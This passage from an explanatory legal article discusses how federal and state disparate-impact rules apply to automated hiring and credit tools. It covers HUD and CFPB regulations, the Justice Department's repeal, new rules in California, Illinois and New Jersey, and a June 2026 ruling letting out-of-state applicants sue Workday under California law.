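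If HUD's regulations were removed, plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims in housing, but there would be no agreed sequence of proof. Courts would have to work out from *Inclusive Communities* who must prove what, and the disagreement about robust causality would matter more. Disparate-impact claims about credit are more vulnerable because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not expressly mention effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation had long recognised an effects test, but in November 2025 the bureau set out to replace that test with a statement that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. A mortgage applicant may be able to use the Fair Housing Act instead, but someone refused a credit card cannot.

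The Justice Department's repeal affects bodies that receive federal money, such as police forces and universities. Private individuals had been unable to enforce the repealed regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so the repeal left hardly anyone to enforce them against recipients of the department's grants. A police force that used a biased hiring model could still face a Title VII claim as an employer.

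States have moved in the other direction. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one, which is a looser test than most that scholars have proposed. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools.

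In the June 2026 ruling, Lin allowed people who live outside California to sue Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, because they alleged that the company designs its tools and screens applicants there. She held that California law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in hiring, so the claims do not depend on whether the employers are also liable. A rejected applicant in Texas may therefore be able to rely on California's rules, whatever happens to the federal ones, if the vendor runs its software from California. The executive order told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact laws, but a court would have to decide that.
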